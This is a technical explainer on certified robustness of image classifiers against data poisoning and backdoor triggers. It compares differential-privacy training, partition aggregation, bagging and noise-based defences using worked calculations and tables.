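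The third column shows the result of a simpler proof, which first bounds the top class's probability after the change to the training data and then uses that bound as the starting point for the change to the image. This proof is valid, but it adds the two shifts directly, so a trigger with μ_test = 1 leaves only 0.28 for the training data. The simpler proof allows a different worst-case classifier for each change. The joint analysis uses the same classifier for both, since a real attacker faces only one. With 16 changed examples, the two shifts are 0.76 and 1, and the joint analysis gives a combined shift of 1.26 instead of 1.76.

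The 6% correction to the Gaussian approximation put the radius of 26 in doubt, but it would raise the total shift for 16 examples only from 1.26 to 1.27, so the radius of 16 looks a little safer.

The table also makes the defence look better than it is by keeping p1 fixed. Adding noise to the test image usually lowers the p1 that a defender measures, even without a trigger, because the noisy image is harder to classify.

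### Why the exact formula is seldom usable

The primal form is also exact for the joint attack, since the worst classifier again compares the likelihood ratio with a threshold. But the defender must know the distribution of the total privacy loss both with and without the attack to use it.

For Gaussian stages, the privacy loss has a Gaussian distribution, and the calculation takes one line. The loss of a DP-SGD step follows no standard distribution, and certifying against the joint attack requires the distribution of the sum of 3,125 such losses and one Gaussian loss.

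Going back to one (ε, δ) pair per stage does not solve the problem. Adding the ε's and the δ's gives a valid but loose guarantee. Finding the best combined guarantee when the pairs differ between stages is #P-complete, according to *Connect the Dots* (Doroshenko, Ghazi and colleagues, 2022), so computer scientists believe no fast algorithm can compute it exactly.

### The numerical route

Saxena and colleagues use a method from Google's differential privacy library that was developed by Doroshenko and colleagues. For an attacker who adds r₊ examples, removes r₋ and moves the test image by up to ρ, the calculation is as follows.

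1. Find a dominating pair for each stage. Every training step has the pair of binomial mixtures for r₊ additions and r₋ removals. The noise on the image has the pair N(0, σ_test²) and N(ρ, σ_test²).
2. Replace each pair with a slightly worse one whose privacy loss takes only values on a chosen grid.
3. Convolve the resulting loss distributions, 3,125 copies for the training steps and one for the test image. The fast Fourier transform makes this quick, but it needs the finite grid.
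4. Read off the profile. Each possible loss ℓ above ε contributes its probability times 1 − e^(ε−ℓ) to δ(ε).
5. Put the profile into the test for p1 and p2, and repeat for every way of dividing R changes into additions and removals.

Step 1 relies on a theorem that Doroshenko and colleagues credit to Zhu and colleagues. If each stage has a dominating pair, the products of these pairs dominate the whole procedure, even if later stages depend on the results of earlier ones. DP-SGD needs the theorem to allow this dependence, and clipping ensures that each step's pair holds for every possible starting point.

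Step 2 is the only deliberately approximate step, and its error must never make δ too small. An older method, Privacy Buckets, rounds every loss up to the next grid point. Doroshenko and colleagues instead calculate the exact δ at the grid points and connect these values with straight lines. The true δ is a convex function of e^ε, so the lines never fall below it.

The joined-up curve is also the exact curve of a pair of distributions on the grid, so a program can convolve it with others. The change in slope at a grid point gives that point's probability under the second distribution, and multiplying this by the likelihood ratio at the point gives its probability under the first. The joined-up curve is the lowest safe curve for that grid, because any such curve must be straight between grid points and no lower than the true values at them.

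For example, a very coarse grid for a trigger with μ_test = 1 might allow only the finite nonzero likelihood ratios 0.5, 1 and 2. The exact δ at these points is 0.595, 0.383 and 0.191, and joining the points gives this pair.

| Likelihood ratio | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | Infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability for the plain image | 0 | 0.192 | 0.232 | 0.385 | 0.191 |
| Probability for the triggered image | 0.191 | 0.385 | 0.232 | 0.192 | 0 |

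The grid has no finite values above 2, so the method conservatively assigns 19% of the probability to an infinite ratio, as if the outcome proved that there was no trigger. Rounding up on the same grid would assign 42% to an infinite ratio and give δ = 0.56 at ε = 0, where the true value is 0.38.

Combining stages increases the grid's error. If the defender also puts the training run with 16 changed examples on this coarse grid and convolves the two, the top class has a guaranteed probability of only 0.45, compared with 0.51 from the Gaussian formula. The defender loses the certificate only because the grid is coarse, and a finer grid would recover it. In Doroshenko and colleagues' experiments, joining the points allowed much wider grid intervals than earlier methods needed for a similar error.

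The stages stay separate until step 3, so a defender can replace one without reworking the others. Saxena and colleagues also combine noise on the test image with Deep Partition Aggregation, which gives a combined profile with a simple formula.

### Small changes to many training images

So far the attacker could turn each poisoned example into anything. In a clean-label attack, the attacker may want every altered image to look normal, so each image changes only a little. For this case Saxena and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the training images as well, before private training uses them. An appendix to their paper gives a theorem for the effect. If the noise has standard deviation σ_in and the changes have norm at most r, the theorem multiplies the δ of private training by

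w = 2Φ(r/(2σ_in)) − 1.

This is the total variation distance between the noisy original images and the noisy altered ones, which is the most the alteration can change the probability of any event.

The proof pairs the random draws for the two datasets so that they match as often as possible. With probability 1 − w, the noisy altered images are identical to the noisy original ones, so training uses the same data in both cases and the attack has no effect. With probability w, the images differ, and the ordinary guarantee for R replaced examples limits the attack's effect.

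### One norm for all the changed images

The theorem describes "additive perturbation of K records" with norm r. Here r must be the joint norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, because the proof compares the noisy versions of all the changed images at once. If each of R images can move by c noise scales, then r/σ_in = c√R. The theorem's wording could also mean a limit of r for each record, and Saxena and colleagues' account of their experiments suggests this reading, since up to R training images may each change by a given distance.

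Other work on noisy training data is consistent with this. Weber and colleagues state their guarantee in terms of the square root of the summed squares. Rose and Oprea limit how much the attacker can change each image, and multiply that limit by the square root of the number of changed images.

If every image can change by one noise scale, w is 0.38 for one image, 0.89 for ten and 0.99 for 26, so the noise soon gives almost no protection. Reading r as a limit per image would keep w at 0.38 for any number of images. At ε = 0, an error probability of 0.1 could then rise to at most 0.48, and the defender would wrongly certify the prediction against an attacker who alters the whole training set. If the published radii for this variant come from the limit per image without the factor √R, they are too large.

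The theorem needs a second repair. Its proof drops the contribution of the case in which the noisy images coincide. That contribution is zero for ε ≥ 0 but equals (1 − w)(1 − e^ε) for negative ε, and the best ε for a certificate is often negative. The failure is easy to see at the extreme. As ε falls towards minus infinity, the δ of any procedure must approach 1, whereas the stated bound never exceeds w. With w = 0.38 and p1 = 0.9, the certificate's term e^(−ε) · (p1 − δ(ε)) would then grow without limit and certify anything. A correct version is

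δ(ε) ≤ w · δ_R(ε) + (1 − w) · max{0, 1 − e^ε},

where δ_R is the profile of private training for R replaced examples. Rose and Oprea's definition of the hockey-stick divergence subtracts max{0, 1 − e^ε} from the start, and with that definition the simple multiplication by w is valid at every ε.

The table shows how much the theorem, with both repairs, adds in the 50,000-image setting. It again assumes two classes, p1 = 0.9 and no trigger on the test image, and that the defender draws the noise on the training images once, before training starts. It counts replaced images, each of which counts as two changes, so private training alone allows 13 instead of 26.

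| Largest change per image, in noise scales | Private training alone | Noise on the images alone | Both, by the repaired theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13 | 164 | 109 |
| 0.5 | 13 | 6 | 17 |
| 1 | 13 | 1 | 13 |

The third column uses only the noise on the images and treats everything after it as post-processing, so the shift is c√R and must stay below 1.28. For very small changes, this simpler argument gives a larger radius than the theorem, which uses only the total variation distance and ignores the other known properties of Gaussian noise. For large changes, the noise on the images adds nothing, so the theorem helps only for changes of intermediate size. All three guarantees hold for the same training run, so a defender can calculate all three radii and use the largest.

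These numbers depend on when the defender draws the noise. The theorem, as written, describes a single training step. If the program draws fresh noise on the images at every step, w multiplies the profile of each step, and the steps then combine by convolution as usual. Many noisy copies of the same image reveal more about the attacker's change than one copy does, so the radius in the first row falls from 109 to about 29. If the program draws the noise only once, the defender cannot apply w step by step, because the results of earlier steps reveal something about the noise.

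This variant also adds noise only to the images, not to their labels. An example with a false label stays distinguishable from the original however noisy its image is, so the variant does not cover the digit attack in *BadNets*, which relabels its poisoned copies. A defender who expects false labels can use the radius from private training alone, or randomize the labels too, as Rose and Oprea do.

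## Certificates from partitioned, subsampled or bounded training

Some alternatives to DP-SGD train ordinary models on small pieces of the data, so that most of the models are trained without poisoned examples. Others add noise to the training data. The certificates for both use the same test on p1 and p2 as those for DP-SGD, and only the privacy profile changes. A smaller group of methods uses no randomness and calculates a range that must contain the trained parameters, whatever the attacker did.

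### One model for each part of the data

Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA), which Levine and Feizi introduced in 2021, splits the training set into disjoint parts by a fixed rule, trains one model on each part, and returns the label with the most votes. A poisoned example can affect only the model that trains on its part. If 90 of 100 models label an image as a 7 and the other 10 label it as a 1, an attacker who changes 39 parts can switch at most 39 votes, which leaves 51 for the 7 and 49 for the 1. Changing 40 parts could produce a tie, so the certified radius is 39.

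This argument needs no privacy theory, but Saxena and colleagues, in *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, rewrite DPA as a private procedure so that they can combine it with other defences. Their version draws one of the N parts at random and trains a model on it. The probability of each class is then its share of the N votes, so p1 = 0.9 in the example. If the attacker has changed R parts, the draw hits one of them with probability R/N, and the drawn part may then show with certainty which dataset it came from. Any other part is identical in both datasets. The privacy profile is therefore

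δ(ε) = R/N for every ε ≥ 0.

The certificate is strongest at ε = 0, which guarantees the top class a probability of at least p1 − R/N after the attack. With two classes, 0.9 − R/100 must exceed 0.5, so the radius is again 39.

This procedure would protect people's records very poorly. It satisfies ε = 0 and δ = 0.01 for one change, but only because it releases one part in a hundred in full. That release does not matter for a certificate, which depends on ε staying at 0 and δ growing only linearly with R, much more slowly than under generic group privacy.

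The radius of 39 counts changed parts, and the splitting rule determines how many changed examples that covers. Rose and Oprea point out that if a hash of each example decides its part, as in Levine and Feizi's method, replacing one example can change two parts, the one that loses the old example and the one that receives the new one. The radius then covers 39 additions or removals but only 19 replacements. If an example's position in the dataset decides its part, a replacement changes one part, but inserting an example near the beginning could shift all the later ones and change every part. Saxena and colleagues' theorem counts each addition, removal or replacement as one change, which is correct only if the splitting rule ensures that each affects a single part.

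With two classes, the radius is always below N/2. A defender who wants a larger radius therefore needs more parts, so each model gets less data. Splitting CIFAR-10 into 100 parts leaves 500 images per model, and models trained on so little data make more mistakes and agree less often.

### DPA against a trigger

Counting votes does not work if the attacker also adds a trigger, because the trigger can change the votes of models whose training data are clean. The privacy version allows the defender to add any randomized procedure at test time, such as Gaussian noise on the image. If that procedure has the profile δ_b and the trade-off function f_b, Saxena and colleagues prove that the combination has

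δ_c(ε) = R/N + (1 − R/N) · δ_b(ε) and

f_c(α) = (1 − R/N) · f_b(α/(1 − R/N)),

where f_c is zero for any α above 1 − R/N. Rose and Oprea derive the same profile by a different route. They also show that it is exact when the attacker changes R parts, uses the largest permitted trigger and leaves no two parts with the same data.

In the example with N = 100, two classes and p1 = 0.9, let the trigger's norm equal the noise scale, so that μ = 1. An attacker who changes 13 parts controls 13% of the draws. In the worst case, the models in these parts were all correct, so the errors, 10% of all draws, make up 11.5% of the remaining 87%. The trigger can raise that share to about 42%. The right label then keeps 58% of the 87%, or 50.4% of all draws, a narrow majority. With 14 changed parts it would keep 49.6%, so the joint radius is 13.

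The trigger thus reduces DPA's radius from 39 to 13. For DP-SGD in the CIFAR-10 setting, the same trigger reduces the radius from 26 to 16, again at p1 = 0.9. With DP-SGD the two shifts combine as squares, whereas in DPA changing a part loses its full share of the votes even without the trigger. These radii do not show which defence is better, since the two kinds of training would not produce the same p1.

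A defender can certify a radius larger than 13 by bounding each model separately instead of using only the average vote. Suppose that 90 of the 100 models each recognize the 7 in 99% of its noisy copies and the other ten do so in 9%, so the average is still 0.9. A trigger with μ = 1 can reduce 99% only to about 91%, and the separate bounds give a radius of 35. This requires a reliable estimate for every model but no additional training.

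DPA also takes little compute by the standards of this field. Rose and Oprea note that the defender trains the N models once, reuses them for every certificate, and repeats only the classification of noisy copies. DP-SGD, by contrast, needs many models, each trained on the whole dataset, to estimate p1.

### Noise on the whole training set

RAB, the backdoor defence by Weber and colleagues, adds Gaussian noise to every training image. It trains many models on different noisy copies of the whole dataset and takes a vote. The attacker's budget is a single number, the norm of all the changes together. The attacker may spend it on a few images or spread it over all of them. If the attacker changes R images, but not their labels, by at most r each and moves the test image by at most ρ, the Gaussian shift is

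μ = √(R · r² + ρ²)/σ,

where σ is the noise scale for both the training images and the test image.

This works well for very small changes but fails for larger ones, because the poisoned images stay in the training set. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, in *BagFlip* (2022), called RAB's certificates practically ineffective and attributed this to the large number of features in each example.

### Bagging

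Bagging hides poisoned examples by leaving most of the data out. It draws k of the n training examples at random, with replacement, trains a model on this bag, and repeats the procedure for thousands of bags. Jia and colleagues turned it into a certified defence in 2021. A bag contains at least one of R replaced examples with probability

δ = 1 − (1 − R/n)^k,

and a bag without any of them is the same whether or not the attack took place. The profile therefore has the same form as for DPA, with this probability in place of R/N. Rose and Oprea recover Jia and colleagues' certificate from it: the prediction is safe if p1 − p2 > 2δ.

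If bags of 100 are drawn with replacement from 60,000 examples, 60 of which an attacker has replaced, each draw selects a poisoned example with probability 0.001. A bag therefore contains at least one poisoned example with probability δ = 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095. With two classes and p1 = 0.9, the certificate holds for δ below 0.4, which corresponds to a radius of 305 replaced examples.

A fair comparison with DPA requires models trained on the same number of examples. With 600 examples per model and p1 = 0.9, bagging certifies 51 replacements, while DPA with 100 parts certifies at most 39. Bagging certifies more because random bags sometimes contain several poisoned examples, so the same number of poisoned examples affects fewer bags. DPA's certificate must cover the case where each poisoned example lands in a different part. However, DPA's vote shares come exactly from its 100 models, while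 bagging's must be estimated, and the confidence margin reduces some of this advantage.

Bagging places no limit on how an attacker alters a training example or its label. It requires the test image to stay fixed, so on its own it certifies robustness only to changes in the training data.

### Bags with random flips

Zhang and colleagues wanted a certificate that also covered triggers. In one of their motivating examples, an attacker adds a particular line of code to some harmless programs in a malware detector's training data, and the detector learns to associate that line with harmless programs. The attacker then adds the same line to malware to get it past the detector.

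BagFlip draws a random bag of training examples and then randomly changes their features. Each feature, such as a black or white pixel, keeps its value with probability q and otherwise takes one of the other possible values. The defender changes the test input in the same way. If the attacker can falsify labels, BagFlip also randomly flips the labels in the bag. The certificate holds for attackers who poison at most a set number of training examples and change at most a set number of features in each of them and in the test input.

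Finding the worst classifier with the Neyman–Pearson lemma requires the likelihood ratio of every possible outcome, where an outcome is a bag with a particular pattern of flips. There are too many outcomes to list, so Zhang and colleagues group them by the number of poisoned examples in the bag and by a second number, t. This is the number of features in which the outcome differs from the clean data minus the number in which it differs from the poisoned data. The likelihood ratio depends only on t, so the program can work with groups instead of individual outcomes, and the number of groups is proportional to k² times the number of features. The program stores probabilities that are too small for ordinary floating-point numbers as exact fractions.

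When Zhang and colleagues tested BagFlip on image classification and malware detection, it matched or beat earlier certified defences against training-only attacks and beat them against backdoors. The team dismissed differential privacy because it could not handle backdoors, a fair criticism of the training-only certificates of the time.

BagFlip's noise suits features with a few possible values. It gives no useful protection against a faint change to every pixel of a photograph, because that counts as a change to every feature. BagFlip also treats the label as another feature, so labels and features must have the same number of possible values and the same flipping probability, a restriction that Rose and Oprea identify. It therefore cannot certify black-and-white images of the ten digits against false labels.

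### Separate budgets for the attacker

Rose and Oprea set four separate limits on the attacker and combine bagging with almost any kind of noise. Their method draws a bag, adds noise to the features, replaces some labels at random if the attacker may falsify them, and adds noise to the test image if the attacker may use a trigger. They certify robustness with the convex program based on f-divergences, so their new contribution is bounding the divergences.

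The bound comes from pairing bags. For every bag from the original dataset, take the bag with the same positions from the poisoned dataset. If s of the k examples in the bag are poisoned and each has moved by at most r, the paired bags are at most r√s apart. With Gaussian noise of scale σ, that is a shift of r√s/σ. The divergence for the whole procedure is at most the average over the pairs:

τ = Σₛ Binom(s | k, R/n) · D(r√s/σ), for s from 0 to k,

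where D(μ) is the divergence between two Gaussians μ standard deviations apart. For total variation, which is the hockey-stick divergence at ε = 0, D(μ) = 2Φ(μ/2) − 1. If the attacker also adds a trigger of size ρ, √(s · r² + ρ²) replaces r√s.

The next table shows the calculation for bags of 100 drawn from 60,000 images, of which 60 are poisoned. The changes have norm at most 1, and the noise has scale 0.5.

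| Poisoned images in the bag | Probability | Total variation for such a bag |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.5% | 0 |
| 1 | 9.1% | 0.683 |
| 2 | 0.45% | 0.843 |
| 3 or more | 0.015% | at least 0.917 |

The weighted average is about 0.066. Bagging alone gives 0.095 because every poisoned bag counts as a complete loss. With two classes and p1 held at 0.9, the noise raises the radius from 305 to about 460. If each image can move by 2 instead of 1, a single poisoned image gives a total variation of 0.955, which raises the average to 0.091 and lowers the radius to about 320.

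The averaging step can make the certificate smaller than necessary because it effectively assumes that the attacker's hypothetical observer knows which positions are in the bag. Without noise, this assumption doesn't weaken the certificate if all the examples are distinct, since the observer can identify them from the bag. With noise, the true divergence may be lower than the average. According to Rose and Oprea, BagFlip's certificate has the same slack, and their framework reproduces it exactly.

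### Results on two digits

The clearest comparison with RAB uses MNIST-17, which contains the 1s and 7s from MNIST and has 13,007 training images. The attacker may change each poisoned image and the test image by at most 1 in norm, but not the labels, so the result does not cover the relabelled digits in *BadNets*. Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 models, and their method had a certified accuracy of over 45% with 2% of the training set (about 260 images) poisoned, while RAB's was zero beyond 0.5% poisoning.

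RAB would have failed even with stronger models. At a noise scale of 1.0, the larger of the two in the experiment, the confidence margin would leave p1 at about 0.9985 even if all 10,000 models agreed, which allows a joint norm of at most 2.96. Seven poisoned images and the trigger have a joint norm of √8 ≈ 2.83, and eight images would exceed the limit. RAB would have to certify a joint norm of about 16 to cover 260 images.

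With bags of 100, as in Rose and Oprea's experiment, a model trains on two of the 260 poisoned images on average. By the binomial sum, a prediction then needs a p1 of about 0.954, which many images can reach when the two digits are easy to tell apart. Bagging without noise could not certify robustness to 2% poisoning with bags of this size, even if the models were unanimous and there were no trigger, because about 87% of the bags would contain a poisoned image and no certificate is possible above 50%.

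### When more noise stops helping

In Rose and Oprea's experiments with unchanged labels, bagging without noise always had the highest accuracy when nothing was poisoned. On MNIST with noise of scale 0.5, the certified radius was much larger when each image could change by at most 1 than when changes were unlimited. At a limit of 2, this advantage had almost disappeared, as the calculation above suggests. Covering larger changes would require proportionally more noise, which would eventually make the images unrecognizable. Rose and Oprea advise using bagging alone in that case.

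The best kind of noise depends on how the defender measures pixel changes. Gaussian noise did best in most cases. Uniform noise was competitive only when the limit applied to the sum of the absolute pixel changes and less than about 1.2% of the data was poisoned. Under the same limit, Laplace noise slightly outperformed Gaussian noise when 1.5% or more of the data was poisoned.

Random labels do more damage than noisy pixels, because a network can still combine hundreds of slightly wrong pixels, but each image has only one label. In the experiments, which kept 90% of the labels correct, label noise improved on bagging only for the two-class datasets. On MNIST-17, strong noise on both images and labels gave certificates with up to 3.5% of the training set poisoned. Bagging alone, with the same bags of 30, cannot certify more than about 2.3%, however well the models agree. Rose and Oprea say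 they do not yet understand well how to divide the protection between smaller bags and more noise.

### Bounding the parameters directly

All of these certificates require many models or many random draws. A deterministic proof can instead track the attacker's possible effects through training. For each parameter, the program keeps a range that contains every value the attacker could cause. At each step, it calculates the range of possible gradients and updates the parameter ranges. If every model within the final ranges gives the same label, the attacker cannot change the prediction. The test input can also be a range, which gives a joint certificate against changes to the training data and the test input.

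Such a proof applies to one specific model and holds without a confidence level. It is fairly easy to obtain for some simple learners. Zhang and colleagues cite deterministic certificates for decision trees and for nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label an input by a vote among the most similar training examples. The nearest-neighbour certificates also cover triggers.

Neural networks are much harder, because small overestimates accumulate over the training steps. Suppose that training estimates a single number w by repeating

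w ← w − 0.1 · (w − m),

where m is the mean of the data, and that an attacker can move m within a range of width 1. The possible values of w can never spread over a range wider than 1, since each step pulls w towards m. A simple program, however, calculates one range for w and another for w − m, and subtracts them as if the two were unrelated. The width then grows by more than 10% at every step and reaches about 13,800 after 100 steps. The bound is valid but useless. More careful methods keep track of how the quantities depend on one another, but a deep network has millions of parameters and trains for thousands of steps, and no program can track all the dependencies exactly.

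According to Rose and Oprea, Sosnin and colleagues (2025) extended abstract interpretation, a program analysis technique that computes with ranges of values, to gradient-based training. Lorenz and colleagues' FullCert (2024) treats the whole training procedure as one long calculation and propagates bounds through it. Saxena and colleagues count FullCert among earlier joint certificates that work only for simple training procedures, particular models or tasks, or narrowly defined attackers.

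## Certified results and their cost in accuracy

The calculations so far assumed p1 was known. In practice, a defender has to estimate it from a limited number of trained models, which caps the certified radius even when every model agrees. Private training also makes the models less accurate and less likely to agree, so fewer predictions get a certificate.

### From votes to a radius

To certify one test image under DP-SGD, a defender goes through these steps.

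1. Train n models on the same dataset, each with fresh random batches and fresh noise.
2. Have every model classify the image, and count the votes for the leading class.
3. Turn the count into a lower bound on p1 that is wrong with probability at most α, for example 0.001.
4. Find the largest R that passes the test on p1 and p2. The value 1 − p1 always works as an upper bound for p2.
5. Abstain if the test fails even at R = 0.

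For step 3, *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* uses the Clopper–Pearson interval. The interval's lower end, p1, is the smallest true vote share that gives a count at least this high with probability α. If all n models agree, p1ⁿ = α, so p1 = α^(1/n). With α = 0.001, 100 unanimous models give p1 = 0.933 and 1,000 give 0.993. Strictly, the defender should use a few separate models to pick the candidate class, since a bound on whichever class leads is slightly too high.

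The certificate covers the models' vote, so a defender who wants the guarantee in deployment must keep the models and take their vote on each new image.

The models train on the dataset the defender holds, so the certificate has to cover the changes that would turn that dataset back into the clean one. If the attacker added 20 photographs, restoring the clean data means removing those 20, so a defender who fears only additions has to test removals. Testing every mix of additions and removals covers both directions.

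Researchers usually measure certified accuracy on clean benchmark data, where the vote margins are largest. If the training run behaves like a Gaussian shift, an attack that makes 20 changes can reduce a prediction's certified radius by up to 20. A prediction with a clean radius of 40 then keeps a radius of at least 20, which is enough to cover the original clean data. If the clean radius is 30, the attack still can't change the label, but the remaining radius may be as small as 10, so the defender may be unable to prove that the label is safe.

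### How the number of models limits the radius

The table gives certified radii for the CIFAR-10 setting with eight passes, where each changed example shifts the run by about 0.048 standard deviations. The radii are calculated for two classes and α = 0.001. Like the others for this setting, they are illustrative and rely on the Gaussian approximation.

| Share of votes for the top class | 100 models | 1,000 models | 10,000 models | Share known exactly |
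|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 15 | 23 | 25 | 26 |
| 95% | 21 | 30 | 33 | 34 |
| 100% | 31 | 51 | 67 | no limit |

With 1,000 models, the defender gets most of the available radius when votes are divided, but the number of models limits the radius when votes are unanimous. Even if all 1,000 models agree, the defender cannot rule out that 0.7% of training runs would give a different label, and the proof has to assume that an attack makes exactly those runs more likely. Using 10,000 models adds only 16 examples to the radius, and using 100,000 adds about 12 more.

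The certified radius also depends on the choice of confidence bound. Xie and colleagues subtracted a fixed margin from the average. With 1,000 unanimous votes and α = 0.001, that method would give p1 = 0.941 and reduce the radius from 51 to 32. The Clopper–Pearson bound is tighter here because a share close to 100% varies little from sample to sample.

The α applies to each image separately, so 10,000 test images can produce up to ten false certificates on average. These may occur together because the same models vote on every image. To be 99.9% confident that all 10,000 certificates hold, a defender can set α to one ten-millionth per image, which lowers the largest radius for 1,000 models from 51 to 44.

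### Certified accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Saxena and colleagues ran their experiments with ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network. They started from weights produced by ordinary training on ImageNet, so the certificates cover changes to the MNIST or CIFAR-10 training data but not to ImageNet. Because the network takes colour images, they repeated the single channel of the greyscale digits three times. Private training used noise of σ = 3, an average batch size of 128 images and a clipping norm of 1, and ran for 8 to 15 passes through the data.

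Two further choices improved accuracy. DP-SGD averaged the gradients of 50 randomly altered copies of each image before clipping, so that the copies together counted as one example. The second choice was how to handle batch normalization, which rescales each image using statistics from the rest of its batch. One poisoned image could therefore alter the gradients of its neighbours, and clipping would no longer limit its influence. Private training usually replaces batch normalization with group normalization, which rescales each image separately. Saxena and colleagues instead kept the batch statistics frozen from pretraining, which gave them significantly more accurate models.

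Training with the copies takes a lot of computation. Eight passes through 50,000 photographs with 50 copies each require 20 million image gradients for one model and 20 billion for 1,000 models. Saxena and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method, but note that the work happens before deployment and often runs in parallel. They do not state how many models they trained.

Their privacy profiles gave higher certified accuracy for DP-SGD than the Rényi accounting of Liu and colleagues. They compared the profiles with both the original, invalid Rényi bound and the corrected one. For a two-class prediction with p1 = 0.9 in the CIFAR-10 setting, the corrected bound certifies only 3 changed photographs, by the same kind of arithmetic as above. The invalid bound, which overstates the guarantee, would give about 20, and the full profile gives about 26.

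Saxena and colleagues also compared DP-SGD with DPA, splitting CIFAR-10 into 100 parts and MNIST into 100, 150 or 200. Each DPA model started from the same pretrained weights and trained for up to 400 passes on its own part, without privacy noise. They claim an improvement over Rényi accounting but do not say whether DP-SGD or DPA is better overall.

At small radii, certified accuracy depends mostly on how many images each method labels correctly with a modest majority. DP-SGD trains on all 50,000 images with heavy noise, while each DPA model trains on 500 images without privacy noise. Theory does not determine which is more accurate. At large radii, each method is limited by the maximum radius it can certify when every vote is unanimous.

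| Method | Highest possible radius, CIFAR-10 | Highest possible radius, MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD, 8 passes, 1,000 models | 51 | 56 |
| DP-SGD, 8 passes, 10,000 models | 67 | 73 |
| DPA, 100 parts | 49 | 49 |
| DPA, 150 parts | – | 74 |
| DPA, 200 parts | – | 99 |

The maximum certified radii for DP-SGD are again approximate. On CIFAR-10, DPA and DP-SGD stop certifying images at about the same radius unless the defender trains thousands of private models. On MNIST, DPA with 200 parts can certify images at radii where DP-SGD with 10,000 models certifies none. DPA also needs no confidence margin for its 200 votes.

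More training passes lower the largest radius DP-SGD can certify, because each additional step reveals a little more about the data. With 1,000 unanimous models on CIFAR-10, that radius falls from 51 at 8 passes to 46 at 10, 42 at 12 and 37 at 15. Certified accuracy also fell with more passes in Saxena and colleagues' experiments. Longer training may still raise certified accuracy at small radii if it makes more predictions correct.

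### Results with a trigger

For the joint certificates, Saxena and colleagues compared ten passes of DP-SGD with 100-part DPA on CIFAR-10, and eight passes of DP-SGD with 100-part and 130-part DPA on MNIST. They trained the DPA models on images with as much Gaussian noise as they added to the test image, so that the models could handle the noise.

Each vote in the joint procedure should come from a new model and a new noisy copy of the image. If one DP-SGD model classifies 100 noisy copies, the 100 votes are not independent, because an unlucky training run would spoil all of them. The number of trained models therefore limits the joint radius too. With ten passes and 1,000 unanimous votes, the largest certifiable radius on CIFAR-10 is 46 changed examples without a trigger, 42 with a trigger as large as the noise scale, and 26 with one twice as large. No certificate is possible for triggers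 larger than about 2.5 times the noise scale.

Few images reach those ceilings, so the ceilings understate how much a trigger weakens the certificate. When the trigger's size equals the noise scale, a two-class prediction needs p1 above 0.841 before the defender can certify it against even one poisoned example.

In a second experiment on MNIST, the attacker could slightly alter up to R training images, instead of adding or removing them, and could move the test image by 0.2. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is enough to brighten one pixel by a fifth of its range, whereas the bright pixel in *BadNets* moves the image by about 1, five times the limit. These results also depend on the theorem about noisy training images, which needs two corrections as published, so the reported radii may not be valid.

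### Why larger radii cost accuracy

DP-SGD divides the noisy sum of gradients by the batch size L, so each coordinate of the average update contains noise of standard deviation ν = σC/L, where C is the clipping norm. Written in terms of ν, the approximate condition for certifying R changed examples with two classes becomes

R < Φ⁻¹(p1) · νN/(C√T),

where N is the number of training examples and T the number of steps. The defender can enlarge the radius by adding noise, clipping harder or stopping earlier, and each of these makes learning more difficult.

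In the CIFAR-10 setting, ν is 3/128, or about 0.023. Noise of this scale is added to every coordinate, so if training adjusts all of ResNet-18's roughly 11 million parameters, the noise vector in one step has a length of about 78, while the average gradient has a length of at most 1. Training can still work because the noise changes direction randomly at each step and partly cancels out, while the useful part of the gradient keeps pointing in similar directions. Weak or rare patterns produce gradients too small to stand out from the noise.

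Clipping removes information more selectively. With a clipping threshold of C = 1, an example with a gradient of length 20 keeps only 5% of its influence. Large gradients tend to come from examples that the model currently gets wrong. Some are poisoned, and others are unusual but correct images from which the model would have learned the most. The algorithm has no way to distinguish them, and the proof depends on treating them alike.

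The shift grows with the square root of the number of steps, so halving the training run enlarges the radius by only about 41% if p1 stays the same. A network that starts from random weights may not have learned much by then, which is one reason to start from a pretrained one.

Extra noise also lowers p1, which offsets part of the gain. For a prediction that starts at p1 = 0.99, doubling the noise is worthwhile as long as p1 stays above 0.88; for a starting value of 0.9, the threshold is 0.74. Predictions near 50% lose their certificates, and some become wrong. The best noise level for R = 50 can therefore be a poor choice for R = 5.

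### Ordinary privacy budgets are too loose

Most work on private training reports accuracy at ε between 1 and 8, a range that offers almost no protection against poisoned examples. *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification* (Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues, 2026) recommends 1, 3, 5 and 8 as standard levels for comparison.

The closed-form privacy profile for two Gaussians can be solved for the shift μ that matches each privacy budget. For ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵, μ ≈ 1.67. One changed example can then shift the distribution of models by 1.67 standard deviations, more than the 1.28 that a two-class prediction with p1 = 0.9 can withstand. Certifying a prediction against even one changed example requires p1 above 0.952. The CIFAR-10 setting with R = 26, by contrast, has ε ≈ 0.15 at the same δ.

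| ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ | Shift per changed example | Radius at p1 = 0.9 | Radius with 1,000 unanimous models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.048 | 26 | 51 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 4 | 9 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 1 | 3 |
| 8 | 1.67 | 0 | 1 |

These radii use the whole privacy profile of a Gaussian procedure, and a single published (ε, δ) pair cannot certify more.

A budget of ε = 8 may still be useful for privacy, because actual attacks on people's data are often weaker than the worst case and nobody needs to prove that a particular inference fails. A robustness certificate must hold in the worst case and cover several examples at once. Models trained at ε = 8 are therefore far more accurate than models trained the same way with an ε small enough to give a useful certified radius.

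### How accurate private image classifiers are

The standard reference point is a 2022 paper by De, Berrada and colleagues, who combined large batches, several altered copies of each image, group normalization and parameter averaging over training. According to Mokhtari and colleagues, these techniques raised accuracy on held-out CIFAR-10 images from 50.8% to 79.7%. In its own comparison, *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) reports that models trained from random weights reached 56.4% on the test set at ε = 1 and 81.4% at ε = 8.

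The accuracy in that comparison also depends on what the guarantee covers. The 2026 method reaches 82.96% accuracy at ε = 1, but it protects only the training images, not their labels. A certificate based on it could cover clean-label attacks but would not cover an attacker who relabels images, as Gu and colleagues did with the digits.

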